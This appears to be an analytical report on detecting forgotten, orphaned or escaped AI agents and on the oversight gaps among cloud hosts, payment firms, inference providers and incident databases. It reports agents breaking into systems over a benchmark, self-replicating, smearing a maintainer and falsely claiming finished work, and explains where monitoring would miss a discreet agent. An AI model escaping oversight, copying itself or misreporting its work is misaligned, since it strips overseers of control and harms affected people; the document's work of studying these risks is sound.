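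All four can look the same from outside. A program answers at the same address day and night, and nobody replies to messages about it. An agent may even be running again within a minute of being shut down without having done anything, because hosting software often restarts any program that stops. An investigator would have to check whether the host's settings or a command from the agent caused the restart. A better test is to cancel the agent's credentials and watch whether it obtains new ones.

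A copy may keep running after a shutdown order because nobody had found it yet. OpenAI took ten days in July to stop the last known copy from its experimental model's family, but that doesn't show that the copy resisted being stopped.

### How many agents companies forget

The main figures on forgotten agents come from companies that sell tools for finding them. One, Arrakis Security, examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over twelve weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start if someone outside the company sent an unsigned request to the right web address. Of all the agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, and 19% used keys that never expire.

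At these rates, a company with 1,000 enabled agents would have 760 that had been idle for 60 days, and about 190 of those would start on an outsider's request. Some idle agents may not have been forgotten, since an agent that prepares a report every 91 days will have been idle for more than 60 days about a third of the time. A quarterly schedule can't explain 180 idle days, so the 44% idle that long is better evidence of neglect. It could still include agents that file an annual tax return or wait for a rare event such as a product recall.

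Arrakis also has a commercial interest in reporting a high number, and its customers may not resemble other companies. They might have unusually many agents or be unusually careful. Help Net Security does not report how many customers there were, so a few large ones could account for most of the agents.

Token Security, another seller of such tools, found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never run but still had working credentials (Help Net Security, *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, 2026). An agent that has never run cannot have escaped, but somebody else could use its credentials.

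Token Security also paid for a survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *Survey Reveals 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), overstates the result in its title. In the survey, 82% of respondents said they had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Those agents are no longer unknown, and the 82% figure doesn't show how many agents each company found. The more useful figure is that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, which would explain why so many of them linger.

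A company may also see an agent's activity without recognising it as an agent's. In another survey, 68% of organisations said they could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026).

The vendors' percentages may be too high, but even if the true figures were much lower, idle agents would far outnumber those that resist shutdown. If a long-idle agent suddenly starts work, the cause could be a quarterly schedule, an employee, a stranger who found the web address, or another agent. An unsigned request doesn't identify its sender, so the company would have to trace it through its network records.

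### When the owner disappears

A forgotten agent becomes an orphan if its owner disappears before anyone switches it off. An ordinary cloud host will usually close the account once the card expires or the prepaid money runs out. The agent could last much longer if it pays for hosting from its own blockchain wallet.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores this possibility through speculative design, which means inventing an object from a plausible future to find its weak points. The paper is an argument and does not document a real orphan. Hu and Fangting suggest that an owner may die, lose the keys, or be an online collective whose members gradually stop taking part. The blockchain records no change in any of these cases, so a dead owner's wallet looks the same as an inactive owner's. Running out of money doesn't reliably end an agent either, because it only freezes,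 and anyone who sends it funds can revive it decades later if the infrastructure still exists.

Hu and Fangting expect an orphaned agent to behave as usual at first and then drift, as newer models replace its original one and its memory fills with whatever it encounters. If they are right, checking for loss of control would be more useful well after the owner disappears than at the time. An investigator could compare the agent's behaviour a year later with a record from when the owner was still in charge, if one exists.

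As a remedy, they invent a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They then try to defeat it, using language models to help play both sides. In the final round, an agent inherits itself by hiring people to pass identity checks for an owner who doesn't exist. A register entry would therefore be weaker evidence of human control than an owner who can act. An investigator could ask the registered owner to pause the agent for ten minutes at an agreed time. An agent posing as its own owner could pass this test by pausing itself, and a real owner who had lost the keys would fail.

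### Agents built to pay their own way

An agent that is ownerless by design needs an income. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence. An agent at Level 1 depends on a sponsor for its accounts and computing power. It reaches Level 2 when it controls its own funds and breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is its total cost over the same period, including inference, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. The host can still switch the agent off, however much money the agent has. At Level 3, the agent copies itself to other hosts, and the copies survive as a group if new ones start faster than hosts remove them. At Level 4, it can also revise its own methods and code when conditions change.

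It is hard for an agent to earn enough to cover its running costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a full week. If the blogging agent had cost that much, it would have had about $32 left for everything else. They consider self-sustaining agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long under realistic conditions. In a 2025 benchmark paper on freelance work, the agents they cite completed only 2.5% of projects from start to finish, though newer models may well do better.

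The best-known attempt is Spore.fun, which a team at the computing network Phala launched in December 2024. Hu and Rong followed it for about four months in *Spore in the Wild* (2025). Each agent issued a *meme coin*, a joke currency whose price depends on attention, and was meant to use the proceeds to pay for its computing. The agent ran in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. If its coin reached a market value of $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If it failed to do so in time, for example within 14 days, it had to delete itself.

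The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. On 18 May 2025, only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. At $75 a day, the earlier estimate for a very active agent, that would cover about four years without further income. So the fact that an agent has run for a long time doesn't show that it is supporting itself, because it may be spending what it earned in one lucky month.

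Spore.fun's agents depended on people more than its slogan, "AI must be created only by AI", suggests. Their income came from speculators who bought the coins. When automated traders started buying up each new coin at launch, the developers wrote patches to protect later generations. The social network X, where the agents advertised, could suspend their accounts and required a phone number for some kinds of access. The developers also kept a kill switch that could end any agent. Hu and Fangting later cite Spore.fun as evidence that agents like the ones they imagine are "not hypothetical" in essence, but the kill switch makes Spore.fun's agents very different from ones that nobody can stop.

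Sigil, the creator of a later project called *automaton*, makes similar promises. Sigil describes an agent that funds, improves and copies itself with "No human operator required" and stops existing if it cannot pay. In the same document, Sigil announces the purchase of more servers for the project's hosting service.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such agents fare. The researchers ran six agents for about twelve weeks from spring 2026. The agents had no assigned task and a starting balance of $600, and they were supposed to earn enough to continue. None did, and from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger bought a book of essays by one of the agents for $5, the first money any of them had earned independently.

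People also repaired failures and created the agents' accounts, because most websites ask for phone verification or a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The agents were not good at keeping themselves running. Early on, one woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. Masumori and colleagues observe that models are much better at solving problems they are given than at finding the problems they must solve to keep themselves going.

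OpenLife also shows how an agent can try to preserve itself without anyone having lost control. The agents ran on OpenClaw, whose standard instructions tell an agent not to pursue self-preservation or replication, but the researchers removed that clause in late April. The agents later devised a scheme they called Escape Pod, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere only after the group agrees that the agent's host has died. An outsider could easily mistake such a move for resistance to shutdown, but the researchers knew about the scheme and could halt any agent. They report no attempts to bypass containment so far, but they don't treat this as a guarantee of safety, because they kept the experiment contained.

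### Looking from outside

Someone with no access to an operator's systems can look for agents in two main ways. One is to scan the internet by sending a short request to every public address and recording which ones reply in a way typical of agent software. OpenClaw, for example, continuously runs a *gateway* that connects the agent to its messaging channels and tools. If the owner has left the gateway open to the internet, a scan may detect it.

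Scans count addresses, so forty agents at one address may be counted once, while one agent that changes address every week could be counted four times in a month. Scans also pick up decoys that imitate agent software, and they miss agents that are behind an ordinary firewall or only make outgoing connections. They are therefore best at finding carelessly installed agents, including many forgotten ones. Repeated scans can find installations that still run the same outdated version after a year. These probably have no attentive owner, but a scan cannot show whether the owner is busy, dead or locked out.

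The other way is to set up a decoy server, or *honeypot*, that has no legitimate users, and record who tries to get in. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose decoys designed for AI agents that carry out attacks. A decoy could include a written instruction that a language model might follow and a simple script would ignore, or it could time the visitor's replies. However, a person who pastes the decoy's text into a chatbot might produce the same result as an agent.

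Because most visitors to a decoy are likely to be simple scripts, even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a decoy gets a million visits a month, 50 of them from agents, and its test detects 90% of those 50. If the test wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other visits, it will produce 45 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, it will produce about ten false alarms, and roughly four in five alarms will be correct.

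Real error rates will remain uncertain until more decoy operators collect data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that there is almost no data on agents' activity and almost no knowledge of how attacking agents behave. They recommend that existing decoy operators start recording visits by agents. They also expect capable agents to vary their behaviour, which would make a test that works this year less reliable next year.

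A correct alarm from a decoy system shows only that an agent visited it. A criminal or a security tester may have sent the agent, and either would still be in full control of it. Decoys also attract only agents that look for systems to enter. A forgotten scheduling agent would never visit one, so a month without visits is weak evidence that no stray agents exist.

Planted credentials can catch attempts to use credentials without permission. If one of the Hugging Face access tokens that OpenAI's agents used in May had been a decoy, its first use would have set off an alarm, because no honest user would have had a reason to try it. The alarm would not have shown that the user was an agent, or that it belonged to OpenAI.

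### Estimating how many agents nobody found

An investigator with two separate lists of agents can estimate how many agents are on neither list. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a scan finds 200 unattended agents, a set of decoys finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The scan therefore found 30 of the decoys' 150 agents, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all agents, its 200 agents imply a total of 1,000:

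N = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different agents, which leaves an estimated 680 unseen. With only 30 agents on both lists, a standard 95% range for the total runs from about 700 to 1,260, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The most doubtful assumption is that an agent found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. It fails if some agents are easier to find by either method. Suppose there are really 2,000 agents, of which 200 are careless and 1,800 are discreet.

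| | Number of agents | Found by the scan | Found by the decoys | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 200 | 80 (40%) | 60 (30%) | 24 |
| Discreet | 1,800 | 120 (6.7%) | 90 (5%) | 6 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 150 | 30 |

The totals match those in the original example, so the estimate is still 1,000, half the true number. The careless agents appear on both lists so often that the lists seem more complete than they are. Adding another 5,000 agents that neither method could ever find would leave all three counts unchanged. An undercount is the worse error for detecting loss of control, because an agent that resists shutdown is more likely to be discreet than one that somebody forgot.

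The estimate can also be too high, because a scan mainly finds agents that accept incoming connections, while decoys mainly find agents that probe other systems. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, half of each type. The scan finds 38% of the agents that accept connections and 2% of those that probe, while the decoys find 5% and 25%. The lists again contain 200 and 150 agents, but only 12 are on both, so the estimate rises to 2,500.

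Mistakes in the lists also change the estimate. If ten of the 30 agents on both lists had changed address between the scan and their visit to a decoy, the investigator would find only 20 matches and estimate 1,500 agents. If 50 of the decoys' 150 visitors were people or scripts, and none of those were on the scan's list, the corrected estimate would be about 667.

A third list would help show whether the first two overlap more or less than chance would predict, but it would not reveal agents that all three methods miss. Researchers could also run harmless test agents, with the hosts' permission, and measure what share each method finds. This would give a direct detection rate for similar agents, but not for agents trying to stay hidden.

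## What could cloud providers, payment firms and network operators collect?

Some companies already have records of what others must infer from scans and decoys. An agent needs a model, a machine and often money, and the suppliers of these keep records for billing and to catch fraud. The suppliers differ in how much they can see and how much of that they can legally inspect. Their incentives to look also differ, which may matter more, because few of them would lose anything from an escaped agent that pays its bills.

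### Model developers and inference providers

An inference provider usually receives the text of every reasoning step, so it has a fuller record than anyone except the operator. How much of that text it may read depends mainly on its contract with the customer. Providers already search the text for misuse. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recount that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Agents did 80–90% of the work. People were directing the agents, so nobody had lost control of them, but Anthropic picked out one group's agents from all its traffic and worked out what they were doing. A provider looking for loss of control would need to do the same and also find out what the customer had authorised.

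The practitioners interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues consistently endorsed two signs in an agent's output: far more work than the task requires, and great sophistication applied to a trivial goal. OpenAI's agents showed the second sign in July, when they broke into another company over a benchmark. A machine learning engineer would also watch for an agent that keeps running code but saves less and less of its work.

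Model providers have a reason to monitor how their models are used, because the press will name them if one attacks someone. But large customers want confidentiality and may leave a provider that reads more than its rivals do. A provider's main limitation is that it can't see work sent elsewhere. In an intrusion into Mexican government and water systems that researchers discovered in February 2026, the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude, so probably neither company had a record of the whole operation.

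### Cloud hosts

A cloud host knows who opened an account, how they pay, which machines they rent and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that hosts turn these records into one figure per customer and report it to the US government twice a year:

compute = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds running × number of chips

Suppose an escaped agent runs a frontier model on 16 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% use, they would perform about 10²³ operations in half a year. That is a thousandth of the US government's 2023 threshold for reporting a large training run, which was 10²⁶ operations. A host that checked only for totals of that size would not notice the agent.

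Hosts could instead look at patterns of use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can distinguish AI training from other work when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. An agent mostly runs a model (inference) rather than training one, so it is even harder to pick out. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether even very heavy inference will remain unusual enough for a host to notice.

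A host could learn much more by reading what customers run, but some customers are making that impossible. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) sets out requirements for agents whose sensitive computations stay hidden even if someone has compromised the cloud. A bank has good reason to want this, but it would also hide the agent's work from a host checking for signs of trouble. The requirements include supervising the agent's actions and attributing them to someone, so a record should exist, but the host might be unable to read it.

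US law restricts what a host may give the government more than what it may examine on its own systems. CDT, a civil-liberties group, says in its statement *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that the Stored Communications Act prevents hosts from disclosing even a customer's email address or card number to the government without a subpoena or similar legal process. The act has exceptions, including one for emergencies that endanger life, but an agent that quietly rents machines would not qualify.

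Hosts already screen for stolen cards, spam and attacks launched from rented machines, all of which lose them money or goodwill. A customer that pays on time and draws no complaints gives them no reason to investigate. Hosts also know little about their customers' customers. Modal could identify the customer whose machine OpenAI's agents used in July, but the agents did not belong to that customer.

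### Payment firms and exchanges

Among these holders, only financial firms have a general legal duty to look for odd behaviour and report it. In the United States, a bank must file a *suspicious-activity report* with the Treasury's financial-crime office if it suspects that a transaction involves crime. It must also file if it can find no reasonable explanation for a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer. This second condition comes close to the definition of an unexplained payment. The duty generally starts at $5,000, counting linked payments together, and the bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar duty from $2,000.

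An agent that spent $75 a day on inference would take 67 days to reach $5,000, and its bank would have to recognise the payments as one series. The 200 agents in the earlier example could escape notice in the same way because each had its own account.

These reports are also confidential. A bank may ask a customer about a payment, but it must not reveal that it has filed a report. The operator may be the only party able to stop the agent, but it might never learn that its bank was suspicious enough to file one. The authorities would receive a report describing a customer and a suspected crime, probably with no mention of an agent.

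Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest extending money laundering and customer identification rules so that financial firms verify which person is responsible for an agent. US policy has not gone that far, but Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that Senator Mark Warner has urged the Treasury to study agents and develop rules for their use in finance. Even strict rules would not affect an agent that steals its computing power, and they would affect an agent with its own wallet only when it dealt with a regulated firm.

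### Network and domain-name operators

An internet access provider can see where its customers' traffic goes but usually not what it contains. Companies that run the domain-name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, can see look-ups and registrations. Communications laws limit what operators may intercept. US law also bars the National Security Agency from monitoring American networks. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, this restriction makes it easier for foreign hackers to hide on rented American machines. It would help an escaped agent in the same way.

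Anyone can read the logs of certificates that websites obtain to encrypt their connections, and archives of which domain names pointed to which IP addresses in the past. Bollinger and colleagues propose searching these records for AI systems that connect to unexpected places or copy themselves to new hosts. One of their interviewees thinks that agents may have recognisable habits, such as favourite domain names, a default cloud provider or stray emojis in routine status checks.

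Another sign, according to Bollinger and colleagues, is that a rogue agent would probably fix the weakness it used to enter a machine, to keep later intruders out. Criminals who hijack servers have long done the same to shut out rivals, so the researchers' claim that this has no direct equivalent among human attackers seems wrong.

Network operators already filter spam, malicious software and floods of traffic because these harm their networks. They have little to gain from studying a machine that causes no such harm. They also have trouble telling machines apart, since a whole office can share one public address, and an agent that uses an ordinary browser on someone's laptop leaves the same network traces as the laptop's owner.

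### Software registries and platforms

Code hosts, package registries and social platforms can read what their users publish, and their terms often let them check private material for abuse. They already look for malicious software, leaked passwords and fake accounts. They also have a direct interest in finding stray agents, which misused several of these services in 2026.

Bollinger and colleagues rate public code repositories as easy to monitor but only moderately informative. They rate non-stop activity as a weak sign, because it is easy to imitate. Public repositories may also contain a shrinking share of AI-modified code. A security engineer told them that people increasingly keep such code to themselves because they don't trust it enough to put their names on it. A platform's main limitation is that it can't see what happens elsewhere, including what an agent does with the files it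 downloads.

The table compares what each holder could contribute to the three kinds of signal.

| Holder | Interactions between agents | Compute and payments | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference provider | Messages that pass through the model, if logging is on | Tokens used by each account | Accounts that never pause |
| Cloud host | Traffic between machines, usually without its content | Machines, hours and chip load | Rentals that no person has logged in to for months |
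| Payment firm or exchange | Who pays whom | Amounts, times and payees | Accounts that still pay after the owner has gone |
| Network or domain-name operator | Which addresses contact which | Connections to inference providers, but not spending | Names and addresses that stay active for years |
| Registry or platform | Posts, comments and shared files on its own service | Little, apart from its own paid services | Accounts that keep publishing |

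### Checking who rents the machines

The US government has been trying since 2021 to make cloud hosts verify their customers' identities. An executive order that January directed the Commerce Department to propose rules, and another in October 2023 extended the task to cover the training of large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January.

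*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), collected in AGORA, would require hosts to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment. Hosts would also have to record the internet addresses from which the customer managed the account, and when, and identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a corporate customer. They would keep all these records for two years after the account closed or was last active. The requirements would also apply to free trials. Customers would be exempt once the host had established that they were American.

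Suppose this rule had applied when the stool-buying agent opened its trial account. If the retailer was American, the host would have kept no extra record. If the retailer was foreign and the agent entered its details truthfully, an investigator could have found out whom to call. The check would not have raised an alarm in either case, because the host would have seen a real company with valid papers. The proposal would also require hosts to report the training, but not the use, of dangerous AI models, which it defines to include those that could evade human control through deception.

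The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. In spring 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the rule as "processing consultation", and AGORA also listed it as unfinished. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the rule's parts on AI training but left the 2021 order in place.

A much narrower duty to check customers took effect on 19 November 2026 under new export rules. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to large amounts of computing power. Suppliers must ask about the data centre's customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Herbert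 Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers and data centres may also need to know about their customers' customers, the gap in checks that the Modal case exposed.

But the rule depends on who owns a customer, not on what the customer is running. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 47 times the 16 GPUs in the example above. The rule matters here mainly as a precedent. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity as a service.

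Governments could extend identity checks and record-keeping duties to companies that sell inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the companies that rent out clusters for training also serve inference requests, so the same duties could in principle apply to both. It also finds that the law on monitoring inference lags behind the technology.

### Identifiers that agents carry

Customer checks identify whoever opened an account, but an *agent identifier* would let a website or trading partner recognise the agent itself. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues include such identifiers among the shared systems outside agents that could govern how agents deal with the world. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think an identifier scheme needs a lasting, verifiable number for each agent, a description of who is responsible for the agent and what it may do, and a registry that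 can confirm or cancel the number.

They illustrate this with an invented hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The hospital registers the agent and receives a signed digital token naming the hospital, the model, the employee who authorised the agent and the one task it may perform. The insurer checks the signature against the registry and lets the agent in. When the agent also asks for a patient's old records, the insurer sees that this is outside the declared task, blocks the request and calls the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent. The insurer could detect the problem without the hospital's logs because the token showed what the hospital had authorised. Companies that receive agents' requests seldom have this information.

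Existing systems do less than this. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth lets an operator sign its agents' requests, so a website can verify which organisation is responsible but not necessarily which of its agents is visiting. Microsoft can identify and monitor agents within a company's own systems. A growing number of schemes aim to work across companies, but none is clearly ahead. The trade publication PYMNTS wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure for verifying who an agent is and what it may do "does not yet exist at scale" (*Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents*).

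| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | What it misses when an agent does not identify itself |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Proposed in the US in 2024, not in force | Agents that rent under a stolen or borrowed identity |
| Ownership checks under the US chip-export rule | In force | Agents on anything smaller than a very large rental |
| Suspicious-activity reports | In force | The fact that a program made the payment |
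| Signed web requests | In use by some operators | Agents that send unsigned requests |
| Identity systems within one company | In use | Agents that nobody registered |
| Card networks' agent schemes | In use in some markets | Agents that enter a card number at an ordinary checkout |
| Identifiers shared across companies | Competing specifications | Agents outside the scheme |

A missing identifier is a useful clue to an escaped agent only if most other agents carry one. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a website, and five of them have escaped control and carry no identifier. If 30% of the others carry one, about 7,000 agents will have none, and one in 1,400 of those will have escaped. If 95% of the others carry one, only about 505 will have none, and about one in 100 of those will have escaped. People don't carry agent identifiers either, so a site that cannot tell an agent in a browser from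 a person would have to count all its human visitors among those without identifiers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that identifiers work much less well for agents that use browsers than for those that connect directly to a service's software.

An escaped agent may also carry a valid identifier, as the hijacked hospital agent did, which would save investigators a great deal of time. If the requests that reached Hugging Face in July had carried OpenAI's signature, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on 13 July. But even if OpenAI had signed its agents' web traffic, these requests probably would not have carried the signature, because an operator would normally add signatures on the route it expects its agents to use, and these agents had found another route.

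Mismatched incentives also hold back adoption. Agent providers would have to issue identifiers, but the websites and companies that agents visit would get most of the benefit for detection. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore recommend starting with critical infrastructure, where regulators could require hospitals and banks to demand identifiers from every outside agent.

Members of Congress have proposed other starting points. One bill would make AI-powered web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose (MediaPost, *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*, 2026). Warner's draft would create a federal registry of trusted agents (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill on agent security (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). It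 calls for national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). This bill comes closest to addressing loss of control, but its standards would not cover an agent that had left its operator's network unless it had entered another organisation's network that followed them.

### Objections to collecting more

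Most of the people in these records would be ordinary customers. CDT objected to the 2024 proposal partly because hosts would have to ask Americans for proof of their status and keep detailed log-in records on foreigners for years. It warned that this might conflict with European privacy law, which bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that agent identifiers raise a similar conflict.

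One reply to the privacy objection is that companies can measure customers' computer use without inspecting its content. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which hosts would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a threshold, without opening the customer's data or code. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention methods that would let a central body notice the same agent in several incident reports without learning which companies had filed them. These protections are reasonable, but a chip-hour counter, which is good at finding huge training runs, would miss an agent on 16 GPUs. Finding small agents would take more detailed records about many more people, so the privacy objection is stronger for monitoring agents than for monitoring training.

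Some business customers can switch off logging, but a provider could still keep the time and size of each request. It needs this information for billing, and it would be enough to notice an account that never pauses. Regulators could also require the customer to keep its own log for a year and produce it after an incident. That would preserve evidence for an investigation but would not help anyone detect the incident, and it would not work if the customer had gone out of business.

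The cloud industry's main complaints about the 2024 proposal were its cost and breadth. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, said that the definition of a cloud service could cover virtually any online service that lets users enter information, and that the government had not shown that identity checks would work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology-policy think tank, argued that the checks would divert resources from finding actual attacks, citing Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time.

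That example is persuasive if identity checks are meant to raise an alarm, but less so if they are meant to find the responsible person after something else has raised one, which is the more realistic use for a stray agent. The cost also depends on what regulators ask for. Hosts already have most of the usage data because they need it for billing, but verifying every trial customer's identity would be new work, and the burden would be greatest for small hosts.

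The remaining objection is that collection would drive the worst cases out of sight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer turned away by one provider can spread its work across several providers or countries. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that capable open-weight models have made control through a few large clouds partly obsolete. Bollinger and colleagues write that someone could run an agent on local hardware to avoid regulators.

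This is a serious problem for catching criminals, who choose their hosts with detection in mind, but it matters less for accidents. The operator whose agent scanned the DN42 network did not pick Amazon to avoid scrutiny, and a forgotten agent stays where its owner left it. Most known cases of agents exceeding their authority began on the systems of large, identifiable companies, where better records would have helped. But if an agent were itself trying to avoid detection and could choose its host, stricter collection at the large clouds would give it a reason to go elsewhere, as it would a criminal.

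## What do incident databases and reporting bodies capture?

Better records at the large cloud companies would help most if someone compared them with other companies' records, but nobody currently has that job. *Incident-reporting bodies*, which collect accounts of AI failures from several sources, come closest, but most depend on the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds its monitor from news articles and had listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards by late 2026. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that the news favours cases with a death or a human story, so it rarely covers technical failures that hurt nobody. The AI Incident Database, which also draws heavily on news reports, contained only a small fraction of the cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found.

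Three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, found their incidents on X. The think tank runs the Loss of Control Observatory, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for the prototype. The Observatory looks for *scheming*, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour that is covert or misaligned but not both. This covers more than loss of control. For example, a coding assistant that falsely claims to have saved a file counts, even if its user can stop it at any moment.

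### From three million posts to 698 incidents

The Observatory's first results cover 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and come from four steps:

1. Software searches X for posts that mention AI, contain a word that suggests scheming or alarm, and include either an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant and keeps borderline ones. It kept 183,420, which the paper calls transcripts, although many probably show nothing unusual.
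3. Claude Opus 4.6 reads each remaining post and its images, and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and that scheming-related behaviour is a better explanation than an ordinary error. The model has instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, and 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers combine posts about the same event, using software and some manual checks. This left 698 incidents.

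Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold one point higher would have left only 182. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh could document the attack, but he could not tell whether somebody had ordered it. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for such an attack. In the Observatory's strongest case, the evidence that nobody ordered the attack therefore comes from the agent's owner, who could have left something out.

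The fourth step makes ecosystem-level signals harder to find. The software merges reports that name the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their descriptions are similar enough. If sixty dental practices each posted about the same odd outgoing messages, the Observatory might record one incident. It could preserve the pattern by publishing how many separate users reported each incident.

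### Did AI systems misbehave more often?

The Observatory's main finding is a large increase over five months.

| | 12 October–12 November 2025 | 9 February–12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The number of incidents per screened post nearly tripled. If people had simply posted more about scheming, incidents would have risen about 1.7 times, so increased posting is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But the comparison accounts only for how much people post, not how good their evidence is, and the score depends on evidence. A vague claim with no screenshot gets a 2, while the same event with a clear transcript can get a 5. If users learned over the winter that screenshots of an agent's reasoning attract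 attention, the count would rise without any change in the agents.

Growing use of agents is a stronger rival explanation. Incidents averaged 2.0 a day in the first period, about 3.6 a day in the 88 days between the two periods, and 10.0 a day in the last. Most of the rise came late, soon after OpenClaw became popular and as developers released several models designed for agents. If the people who post such incidents on X used agents five times as much in February as in October, an unchanged rate of misbehaviour would account for the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the total number of interactions, which only the developers could supply.

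Classifier error is less likely to have created the trend. The researchers tested nine models on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, and the experts scored 0.70 against each other. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts slightly inflates its score. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar pilot with eight models, because the tracker also uses language models to classify incidents.

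But 52 posts are far too few to show how many of the 895 are false alarms. If the classifier wrongly accepts 0.1% of irrelevant posts, about 180 of the 895 are false alarms, or one in five. At 0.3%, about 550 are, which is most of them. The test can't distinguish between these rates, because even a classifier with no false alarms in 52 attempts could have an error rate of nearly 6%. Having people check a random hundred of the 895 would give a much better estimate.

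If the share of posts wrongly counted as incidents stayed the same, the totals would understate the growth in real incidents. Suppose 40 of the 65 incidents in the first period were false alarms. With 1.7 times as many posts to screen, the last period would have about 69 false alarms, and real incidents would have risen tenfold, from 25 to 250. False alarms could explain the rise only if posts became easier to misread, for instance because more people shared logs from agents with theatrical personalities.

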